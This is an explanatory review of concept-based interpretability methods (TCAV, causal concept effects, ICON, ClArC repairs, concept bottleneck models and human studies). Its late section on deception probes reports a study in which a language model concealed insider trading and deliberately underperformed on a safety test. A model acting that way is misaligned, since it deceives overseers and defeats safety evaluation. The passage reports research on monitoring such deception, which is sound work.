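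The test removed at least one misleading result. In GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, the "dotted" concept scored high for zebras at one layer, but that score failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" always ranked as the most important concept for zebras.

However, every refit uses the same concept images. If most of them show zebras, every refit can produce a CAV that also points partly towards a horse-like outline, such as (0.8, 0.6) in the two-neuron network. The derivative along this CAV is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for every image, so the score is 1 in every refit. Stripes would then pass the test even though the network's prediction doesn't depend on them.

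### A network that could read the caption

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a one-word caption at the bottom. In one training set, the caption always named the right class. In the others, a random word replaced the correct caption in a chosen share of the photographs. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

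The researchers then tested the networks on photographs without captions. If a network's accuracy stayed high, it had presumably learned to use the picture. To compute the TCAV scores, they trained "picture" CAVs on each class's images and "caption" CAVs on images with all the pixels outside the caption shuffled.

For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and all had high TCAV scores for it. For cucumbers, the less reliable a network's training captions were, the more accurate it was without captions and the higher its TCAV score for the picture.

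The agreement is encouraging, but the known answer is only approximate. Accuracy without captions measures whether the picture is enough, but a network that classifies correctly without a caption might still use one when it is there. The experiment also favoured TCAV because shuffling the pixels kept the picture out of the caption examples. Analysts can rarely separate concepts this cleanly. Photographs of zebra stripes with no trace of a zebra's shape, for example, are much harder to collect.

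### Scores that differ between layers

The same concept can have a high TCAV score at one layer and a low one at the next. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) derives conditions under which a concept's CAVs in different layers are inconsistent, and supports them with experiments. For example, suppose a later layer computes b = max(0, a₁ − 1). Raising a₁ by 0.5 leaves b at 0 for an image where a₁ starts at 0.2, but increases b by 0.5 for an image where a₁ starts at 1.2. No single step in the later layer therefore matches that step in the earlier layer for both images.

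He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, propose replacing the separate CAVs with one global vector per concept. Their method has four steps:

1. For each layer, an encoder compresses the layer's CAVs into lists of equal length, and a decoder learns to reverse the compression.
2. A further network brings the compressed CAVs for the same concept at different layers closer together, and moves them away from CAVs trained on two random sets of images.
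3. Another network combines the aligned CAVs into one vector.
4. The decoders translate this vector back into each layer, where the researchers compute TCAV scores as usual.

The table gives their results for zebras in GoogLeNet, as the average score across layers followed by its standard deviation.

| Concept | Separate CAVs | Global vector |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.783 ± 0.185 | 0.699 ± 0.042 |
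| Zigzagged | 0.647 ± 0.232 | 0.503 ± 0.027 |
| Dotted | 0.463 ± 0.218 | 0.373 ± 0.019 |

The TCAV scores vary much less across layers with the global vector, but the loss in the third step directly penalises this variance. The low variance therefore shows that the training worked, not that the scores are right. He and colleagues also present the lower scores for irrelevant concepts as an improvement, but the score for "dotted" moved away from the neutral value of 0.5. Taken literally, its score of 0.373 means that adding dots lowers the "zebra" output for most zebra photographs.

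Differences in a concept's scores between layers can also be real. A network might combine stripes and outline into a single "zebra" feature halfway through, after which a separate direction for stripes no longer affects the output. Forcing the scores to match across layers would hide this change.

### Credit from correlated concepts

A concept can also receive a high score because it accompanies something the network does use. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, tested this with a network that classified a single red or green bar as horizontal or vertical. They generated the pictures themselves, so they could change only a bar's colour and measure the average change in the network's predicted probability. The table compares this true effect with the TCAV score for colour.

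| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | True effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the network ignored colour, yet the TCAV score was well above 0.5. In another dataset, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical ones were red. The true effect was again zero, but the TCAV score was 1.0. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and orientation distorted the TCAV score, as in the example of the CAV that points partly towards the outline.

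Another possible reason is that the two measures use different outputs. TCAV uses the class output before it is converted to a probability, and even a tiny change in that output counts if it is consistent. When the network is already confident, such a change hardly affects the probability. For example, raising a yes-or-no classifier's output from 9 to 10 raises its probability only from 0.99988 to 0.99995. TCAV put the four datasets in roughly the right order, but its scores were too close to 1 to show how large the effects were.

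*ICON decomposition* handles correlated concepts by analysing them together, with the task label as one more variable. It first finds the weighted sum of activations and the weighted sum of concepts that vary together most strongly. It subtracts what this pair explains and repeats the search until a new pair adds very little. For each weighted sum of activations, it then enters the concepts one at a time, starting with the one with the largest weight. Each concept is assigned only the variance that the earlier ones didn't explain. The method reports the rest as unexplained, so the shares for a layer always add up to 1.

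For example, suppose one of these sums of activations exactly follows a patient's sex, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex. Examined alone, income would explain 0.6², or 36%, of the variance. It would get the same share if it entered first, leaving 64% for sex. If sex entered first, it would get 100% and income would get nothing. The data alone can't determine how to divide the shared part, and the paper describes its rule as a convention chosen to reduce false alarms.

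The researchers tested ICON on skin lesion classifiers. They trained ten networks, adding a picture of a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma training images. Across these networks, ICON's share for the lens in the output layer rose from about 0% to 43%. They then examined the network trained without the lens, using test sets in which the lens and melanoma were increasingly correlated. A linear probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the lens, while ICON attributed less than 1% to it in the last two layers.

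The results also show how following a concept through the layers can help tell whether a network uses the concept or only encodes it. The network trained on images without a lens still encoded the lens in its early layers, simply because it was in the image, but the lens's share vanished in later layers. In a network trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images, the share remained large through to the output.

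In another test, a network predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60% accuracy. A probe ranked sex highly, along with the task label and several health-related concepts, while ICON mainly highlighted sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The retraining is stronger evidence than the ICON result, because ICON only measures which concepts and activations vary together. ICON could also miss a shortcut that is strongly correlated with the task label, because it attributes their shared variance to the label when the label has the larger weight. It also assumes that the layer encodes concepts linearly. The paper recommends checking ICON's results with targeted tests, such as images in which the suspected concept takes unusual values.

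### Reading a concept and representing it

Even when no other concept interferes, the direction that best detects a concept may be the wrong one for testing its effect on the prediction. In the earlier example where a₁ is stripes plus brightness and a₂ is brightness alone, the best detector has weights (1, −1), but adding stripes moves the activations along (1, 0).

Suppose the output for the class "night scene" depends only on darkness, so that h = −a₂ and the gradient is (0, −1). Along (1, 0), the derivative is 0, which is correct because stripes have no effect. Along the detector's weights, scaled to length 1, it is 0.71 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1. The derivative is positive because a step along these weights adds stripes but also darkens the image, which raises the output.

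Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, give each concept two directions. In the simplest version of their model, the activations are

a = αs + βd

where α is the amount of the concept, s is the direction that represents it, and βd is unrelated variation. The reading direction w has to satisfy w · s = 1 and w · d = 0, so that w · a equals α. In the example, s is (1, 0), d is (1, 1) and w is (1, −1). The reading direction can show where in an image a concept appears, while the representing direction is the one to use for predicting how the output responds.

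Their method learns both directions without concept labels and names them afterwards. But the representing direction can also be estimated from an existing detector's scores z:

s = cov(a, z) / var(z)

This measures how much each activation changes, on average, when the score rises by one unit. Pahde and colleagues use the same formula with concept labels in place of z and call the result a pattern-based CAV. For yes-or-no labels, it points in the same direction as the difference of means.

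One experiment tested whether TCAV scores depend on using pattern-based CAVs or CAVs from classifier weights. It used generated pictures of birds from ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as the beak or the wings, with all other parts random. An accurate network has to use the defining part, so that part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, another image classifier, pattern-based CAVs gave the largest possible difference from 0.5 for every class, while CAVs from classifier weights fell short of that maximum. For wings in VGG16, noise in the classifier's weights made the overall sensitivity negative for some images.

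In ResNet18, every kind of CAV got a perfect result, even though the maps showed that the concepts were poorly localised. This may be because only averaging and a linear layer follow the network's last block. If the researchers used that block's output, each score had to be 0 or 1, and any CAV would have looked perfect.

They also retrained networks to stop responding to a timestamp on skin images, by penalising the squared derivative along the timestamp's CAV. In VGG16, the share of the prediction attributed to the timestamp fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern-based CAV, but only to 0.54–0.60 with CAVs taken from classifier weights. The choice of CAV made little difference to this measure in ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0.

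Like any difference of means, pattern-based CAVs can pick up correlated concepts. When the ICON researchers examined a network trained on data without timestamps, a score based on these CAVs still gave the timestamp about 9% of the total importance.

### Removing a concept's direction

A more direct test removes the concept from the activations and lets the rest of the network run. For a direction v of length 1, the simplest way is

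a′ = a − (a · v)v

In the two-neuron network, removing (1, 0) from the zebra's activations (1, 1) leaves (0, 1). The output stays at 2, so the network doesn't depend on the stripes. Removing the mixed CAV (0.8, 0.6) instead leaves (−0.12, 0.16), and the output falls to 0.32. The network now seems to depend on stripes, but only because the removal also took away most of the outline.

Where reading and representing directions differ, removing a concept cleanly requires both. Suppose a photograph in the brightness example has 2 units of stripes and 1 of brightness, so its activations are (3, 1). Applying the simple formula to the reading direction gives (2, 2). The stripes are gone, but the brightness has doubled. Applying it to the representing direction gives (0, 1), which the detector reads as −1 units of stripes. The correct result is (1, 1), with no stripes and the original brightness.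 It comes from measuring the amount with w and subtracting it along s:

a′ = a − (w · a)s

A related test, RCAV, adds the concept instead of removing it. It moves the activations a fixed distance along the concept's direction and measures the change in the class probability. Because the step is finite, the test can detect effects that a derivative misses, such as an output that changes only once an activation passes a threshold. A score from −1 to 1 measures how consistently the probability falls or rises across a dataset, and comparison with random directions shows whether the effect is larger than chance. Doumanoglou and colleagues run this test with the representing direction.

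Removal assumes that the chosen direction carries all of the layer's information about the concept and nothing else that the network needs. Researchers can easily check the first part by training a new detector on the altered activations. If it can still find the concept, the removal was incomplete. The second part is harder to check, although removing random directions of similar importance gives a useful comparison. The altered activations may also be unlike any that the network normally produces. Many layers never output negative numbers, for instance, so the −0.12 above might cause a change that has nothing to do with stripes.

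### Changing the concept in the image

Goyal and colleagues avoid the search for a direction by changing the concept in the input. They define the causal concept effect as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where f(I) is the network's output for an image I and E is the average over images. The notation do(C = 1) means that someone has set the concept to "present" and left everything else alone. Simply comparing photographs with and without the concept would give a different result. If bicycles often appear near cars, a bicycle classifier will give higher outputs for photographs with cars, even if editing out the cars would change nothing.

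The effect is easy to measure for coloured bars, but few concepts in photographs are so easy to change. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that generates images from random numbers, a concept label and a class label. In one version of their method, they generate two images from the same random numbers, one with the concept and one without, and compare the classifier's outputs. In the other, they encode a real photograph, generate a version with the concept switched, and compare the classifier's outputs for that version and the original.

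They tested both versions on photographs of bathrooms and showers, some with an object pasted in. When the object appeared in 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers, its true effect on the "bathroom" output was 0.69. The first version, which generates both images, gave an estimate of 0.65, while the second, which starts from a real photograph, gave 0.35. The second version compares a real image with a generated one, so the classifier may also be responding to flaws in the generated image.

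Two checks can expose a bad generator. Switching the class should have a large effect, and switching a random label should have almost none. On coloured digits, the estimated effect was 0.152 for the class, near the maximum of 0.2, and 0.003 for the random label. Goyal and colleagues point out that passing these checks doesn't guarantee a correct estimate. The generator may have learned the same correlations as the classifier, so that adding a bicycle also adds a car. Some concepts also can't change alone, since a mainly black wing can't become mainly brown without ceasing to be mainly black.

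### What a null result means

The tests can all return "no effect" for a concept that the network uses.

| Test | Main assumption | Meaning of a null result |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | The CAV points along the direction that represents the concept | Small steps don't raise or lower the output consistently |
| Removing a direction | The direction carries all the information about the concept and nothing else the network needs | The network didn't need that information for these images |
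| Changing the image | The edit changes only the concept | The average effect on these images is close to zero |

An average can hide effects that cancel out. If adding stripes raises the output by 0.3 for half the images and lowers it by 0.3 for the rest, the causal concept effect is zero and the TCAV score is likely to be near 0.5. The results for individual images would show both effects.

A network may also have two cues, either of which is enough for its prediction. Suppose the "zebra" output is max(a₁, a₂), the larger of the activations for stripes (a₁) and outline (a₂). For a photograph with activations (0.9, 1), removing the stripes leaves the output at 1, and the derivative with respect to a₁ is 0. If a bush hides the outline and the activations become (0.9, 0), the output depends entirely on the stripes. The tests therefore need to include images in which other likely cues are missing.

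Editing the stripes out of a photograph sometimes changes the network's answer even though removing the detector's stripe direction from a layer does not. In that case, the network may use stripes but rely on information about them that the detector doesn't read. That information could be in another direction of the same layer, or it could bypass the layer through one of the shortcut connections that many networks have.

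## What have concept detectors been used for, and did they help?

Much of the research on concept detectors doesn't measure whether they are useful in practice. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used the CUB bird dataset, where correcting a concept has no clear practical purpose. To find out whether a detector helps, researchers need a task with a practical goal and a baseline, such as an ordinary classifier or a person working without the concepts.

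### Comparing a medical network with a specialist

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it on a five-level scale, using signs visible in photographs of the back of the eye. Kim and colleagues computed TCAV scores for these signs in a network that predicts the grade, and compared the scores with a specialist's knowledge of which signs belong to which grade.

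The scores agreed with the specialist's knowledge for the most severe grade, but not for level 1, the mild form. Level 1 scores were high for microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), as expected, but also for HMA, a sign that covers both bleeding and microaneurysms and is more common at level 2. This matched a known fault in the network, which often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The specialist said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight at level 1.

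The network's errors already showed that it confused the two levels, and TCAV suggested a reason. But Kim and colleagues did not change the network's use of HMA to see whether its grading improved. Since HMA includes microaneurysms, which do belong to level 1, its CAV may also have responded to them. The case shows how a specialist can use TCAV to form a hypothesis, but it provides no evidence that the hypothesis was right or that patients benefited.

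### Repairing a network that uses the wrong feature

Once analysts find that a network relies on an irrelevant feature, they can try to remove that reliance. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five repair methods on networks they had trained on biased data. In their simplest dataset, Squares, the network classifies a small square as dark or bright, but in 98% of the training images the brightness of the background indicates the correct answer. The resulting network was 97.5% accurate on validation images with the same bias, but only 51.1% accurate when all four combinations of square and background were equally common.

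Two of the methods use a CAV for the irrelevant feature. P-ClArC removes differences along the CAV v by moving every image to the same position in that direction:

a′ = a − [v · (a − z)]v

Here v has length 1, and z is the average of the activations for images without the feature. If v = (1, 0) and z = (0.2, 0.7), the activations (3, 1) become (0.2, 1). Delzer and Bender then retrained the later layers. RR-ClArC instead retrains the network with a penalty on the squared derivative of its output along the CAV. For both methods, Delzer and Bender fitted the CAV to images from a single class, because across classes the irrelevant feature usually accompanies the relevant one and the CAV would mix the two.

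Two baselines use labels for the irrelevant feature but no CAV. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a set in which every combination of class and irrelevant feature is equally common. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the combinations on which it does worst.

The fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), generates altered images that change the network's answer. A teacher decides whether the true class has also changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label, so that the network learns to ignore the alteration.

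The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and irrelevant feature. Delzer and Bender made two biased versions of every dataset except Follicles. The first four rows show the versions in which the feature predicts both classes equally well. The last row is the average over all nine versions, calculated from their results.

| Task (irrelevant feature) | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
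|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles (size) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |
| Average of nine versions | 64.7% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 78.9% | 84.1% |

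RR-ClArC beat both baselines on seven of the nine versions. This is evidence that a CAV can help repair a network, but the conditions put the baselines at a disadvantage. Except in Follicles, the training data had only eight images of each rare combination, and most of the networks had already memorised them. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that DFR would probably have done better with images the network hadn't been trained on. CFKD had an advantage because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on unbiased data.

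The CAV methods also require labels showing which images contain the irrelevant feature. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels with SpRAy, which groups heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each prediction. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions. On the tissue images, it sometimes grouped pictures by the presence of a black bar instead of by hospital. With the usable labels, RR-ClArC beat both baselines only on the two versions of Squares, and it lowered accuracy on Follicles from 72.5% to 68.8%. P-ClArC improved on the original network in all five cases, though not always by more than the baselines did. An analyst who already suspects a particular artefact could instead look for examples by ranking images along a CAV.

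The settings were also hard to choose, because most validation sets contained only two images of each rare combination, so a poor setting could look good by luck. Even on Follicles, which had more, the version of P-ClArC chosen using the validation images had 76.6% test accuracy, while another kind of CAV would have given 81.1%. Delzer and Bender also trained only one original network for each dataset version, so differences of a few percentage points between methods could easily be due to chance.

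### What people learn from explanations

Kim and colleagues tested whether people could use saliency maps to work out what a network relies on. They used their networks for captioned photographs, for which they knew roughly whether the picture or the caption mattered more. Fifty people recruited online judged from the maps how much each mattered. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

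TCAV's ranking of the picture and caption matched the known answer, so Kim and colleagues regard the experiment as evidence in TCAV's favour. The experiment shows that saliency maps failed to give participants that answer. But the participants did not see TCAV scores, so it does not show whether they would have understood TCAV any better.

Explanations made of concepts can also be too long. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran human studies as part of their work on dataset choice, and found that people could handle at most about 32 concepts and that longer explanations were much less useful. A typical CUB model uses 112 attributes, far above this limit. A model can still compute many concepts if the explanation shows only those that contributed most to the answer, but the reader then doesn't see the combined effect of the rest.

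### Using models to judge explanations

Many recent bottleneck models use concept lists written by language models, so there are no human labels to compare the models' concept scores with. In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) instead asked people which of two explanations they found more useful. Each explanation listed up to five concepts, ranked by the concept score multiplied by its weight in the label predictor. Participants saw the image, its true class, and each model's prediction and explanation. They could also call the two explanations equally good or equally bad.

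Three people judged each of 900 pairs, which covered birds, everyday objects and scenes. All three agreed on only 31.4% of the pairs, counting both kinds of tie as one answer, and 12.1% had no majority.

To avoid repeating this work for every new model, Karadag and colleagues tested five small multimodal models as judges. Each judge gives an explanation a whole-number score from 1 to 9, without seeing the competing explanation. The benchmark adds up the five scores and rescales the total to a range from 0 to 1:

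quality = (total − 5) / 40

If the judges give scores of 6, 7, 5, 8 and 6, the total is 32 and the quality is 0.675. Scoring each explanation separately avoids a problem with direct comparisons, where swapping the order of the two explanations changed a judge's preference in 17% to 33% of cases.

| Human judgments included | Agreement with the five judges | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences | 70.7% | 50.0% |
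| Clear preferences and ties | 56.9% | 34.9% |
| Clear preferences, all three people agreeing | 83.3% | 50.0% |

The five judges together agreed with people more often than the best single judge did on clear preferences (63.3% for the single judge), but slightly less often when ties counted (57.5% for the single judge). Karadag and colleagues chose this scoring method from 21 combinations of scales and judges by comparing them with the same human answers, so agreement on new images may be lower. Since the five judges disagree with people on almost three in ten clear preferences, small differences between models are unreliable, such as those between the benchmark's top three models on scenes (0.605, 0.596 and 0.582).

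The benchmark measures something that accuracy doesn't capture. Of the five models tested on everyday objects, the most accurate, at 84.1%, had the lowest explanation score. But neither the people nor the judges could check whether the detectors responded to the concepts they were named for. A high score therefore means an explanation is likely to convince people, which could be harmful if the model's answer is wrong.

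### Do concepts help people decide?

Measuring how often people get the answer right is a more direct test of whether an explanation helps them make decisions. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, did this with 705 participants. About half classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and the others distinguished two species of sparrow. Each person received one of four kinds of help and judged ten items without being told whether their answers were right.

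The bottleneck model used six concepts for each task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Bogani and colleagues kept the list short to avoid overloading people, citing Ramaswamy and colleagues. They chose the ten items so that the model was right on eight. The table shows how often the participants were right.

| Help provided | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
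| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Model's answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Model's answer and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

In both tasks, people did better with the concepts than with no help. They also scored two to four points higher than people who saw only the model's answer, but none of these differences was statistically significant. This second comparison is more useful because an ordinary classifier could also provide an answer. The average with concepts was only slightly higher than the 80% people would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

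Some results suggest that concepts can help people notice a model's mistakes. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. People were also more likely to change concepts that the model had got wrong. In the bird task, they changed 33% of these, compared with 5% of the concepts it had got right.

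About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the bird task, accuracy in that group rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.049). But the exclusion weakens the comparison, because people who try out different concept values may be more careful in general, and the group that saw only the answer still included its less careful members. Bogani and colleagues argue that greater care can't fully explain the result, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since extra care may help more with unfamiliar birds than with familiar kinds of email.

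The bird task was also favourable to the model, because Bogani and colleagues chose photographs that clearly showed all six concepts and checked the labels by hand. With ordinary CUB photographs and species-level labels, people might correct a concept to match what they see and get a worse prediction.

They found no overall loss of trust in the model. However, people who had changed at least one concept gave lower ratings for whether the system could outperform a novice than people who saw only its answer. Seeing the model's mistakes may have caused this, in which case lower trust could be appropriate.

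Bogani and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments on whether concepts improve people's performance. These had only 13 and 15 participants per group and used games instead of typical classification tasks, so the 2026 study is much stronger evidence. But that study covers only two-way choices by members of the public, and doctors reading x-rays might benefit more or less than they did.

### When correcting concepts beats an ordinary classifier

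Skirzyński and colleagues built an artificial task in which they could control the concepts, their labels and the quality of the corrections. A model has to sort pictures of robots into two types by their body parts. An ordinary network trained directly on the types was 88% accurate. The table shows the accuracy of a standard bottleneck model with different concept lists. The last three columns show its accuracy after all the concepts the model is uncertain about have been corrected.

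| Concept list | No corrections | Perfect corrections | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that determine the type | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Parts an annotator would list | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| The annotator's list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
| Words chosen by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 49.9% |

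The bottleneck model beat the ordinary network by four points when it had exactly the right concepts and perfect corrections. It did worse than the ordinary network when the corrections came from a simulated expert that was right about each concept 80% of the time.

Accuracy was higher when the expert was asked fewer questions. With at most one correction per robot, it was 88.6%, about the same as the ordinary network's. Further corrections probably lowered it because the expert's mistakes replaced correct scores. With perfect corrections, accuracy reached 91.8% after one concept was corrected, which was almost the whole gain.

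The type of mistake mattered as much as the number. The language model's answers were also about 80% correct, but they were no better than chance on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Across the two human-made lists, the language model recovered 11% of the possible gain from corrections, compared with 42% for the simulated expert.

Even perfect corrections may not be enough if the annotator's list leaves out some concepts. The robots' feet are either flat or pointed, and each type comes in several shapes. The training pictures contained only six of the ten shapes, so an annotator would list only those six. For a robot with one of the other four shapes, all six concepts are absent, and corrections can't indicate whether the feet are pointed. With every concept corrected, the model was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the rest. With this list, three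 more flexible designs, including concept embeddings, also failed to beat the ordinary network.

Even perfect corrections reduced accuracy on the machine-made concept lists. Skirzyński and colleagues traced this to leakage, meaning that the label predictor had relied on the exact concept scores. When they replaced each score with the model's own yes-or-no prediction for that concept, accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though the predicted concepts stayed the same.

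Restricting the label predictor's weights can also remove most of the benefit of correcting concepts. Having knees makes one type less likely, but the detector recognises knees no better than chance. When the researchers prevented the label predictor from giving knees a negative weight, accuracy without corrections rose, but correcting every concept then added only one or two points instead of about eight.

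Concepts gave a much larger advantage on the benchmark's second task, which is to check whether a completed 9 × 9 Sudoku is valid. The 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block contains every digit once. A model can leave uncertain boards to a person, with a target of 99% accuracy on the rest. At the higher image resolution, the standard bottleneck model handled 79.8% of the boards without help, compared with 2.6% for the ordinary network.

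The ordinary network learned from one label per board, while the bottleneck model also had 27 concept labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the bottleneck and how much from the extra labels. The task also suits concepts unusually well, because a simple rule gives the answer from the concepts alone. This suggests that bottlenecks are most promising for routine checks with explicit rules, such as whether a form has all its required sections.

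### Probes that monitor language models

People also use probes to look for properties of a language model's behaviour, such as deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the probes on situations in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, a probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers consider this promising but not reliable enough as a defence against deception. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, only about 1% of the flagged responses would be deceptive. These error rates also don't show whether a probe works better than simply having another model read the responses.

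### Which uses have evidence of benefit

The best evidence that concept detectors help comes from repairing networks. When analysts know which images contain an unwanted feature, CAV-based methods can beat standard alternatives on small, heavily biased datasets. Without reliable labels for that feature, the advantage is much less certain. Automated checking has also beaten an ordinary network by a wide margin, but only on an artificial task whose rule the concepts fully capture.

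The evidence supports giving people a model's help with decisions, but doesn't yet establish that showing them concepts helps more than showing them the model's answer alone. The retinopathy case is still only a demonstration, and agreement with human preferences in CBX-Bench doesn't show that better-rated explanations lead to better decisions. Studies have measured the error rates of deception probes, but justifying their use would require comparing them with monitors that read only the text.
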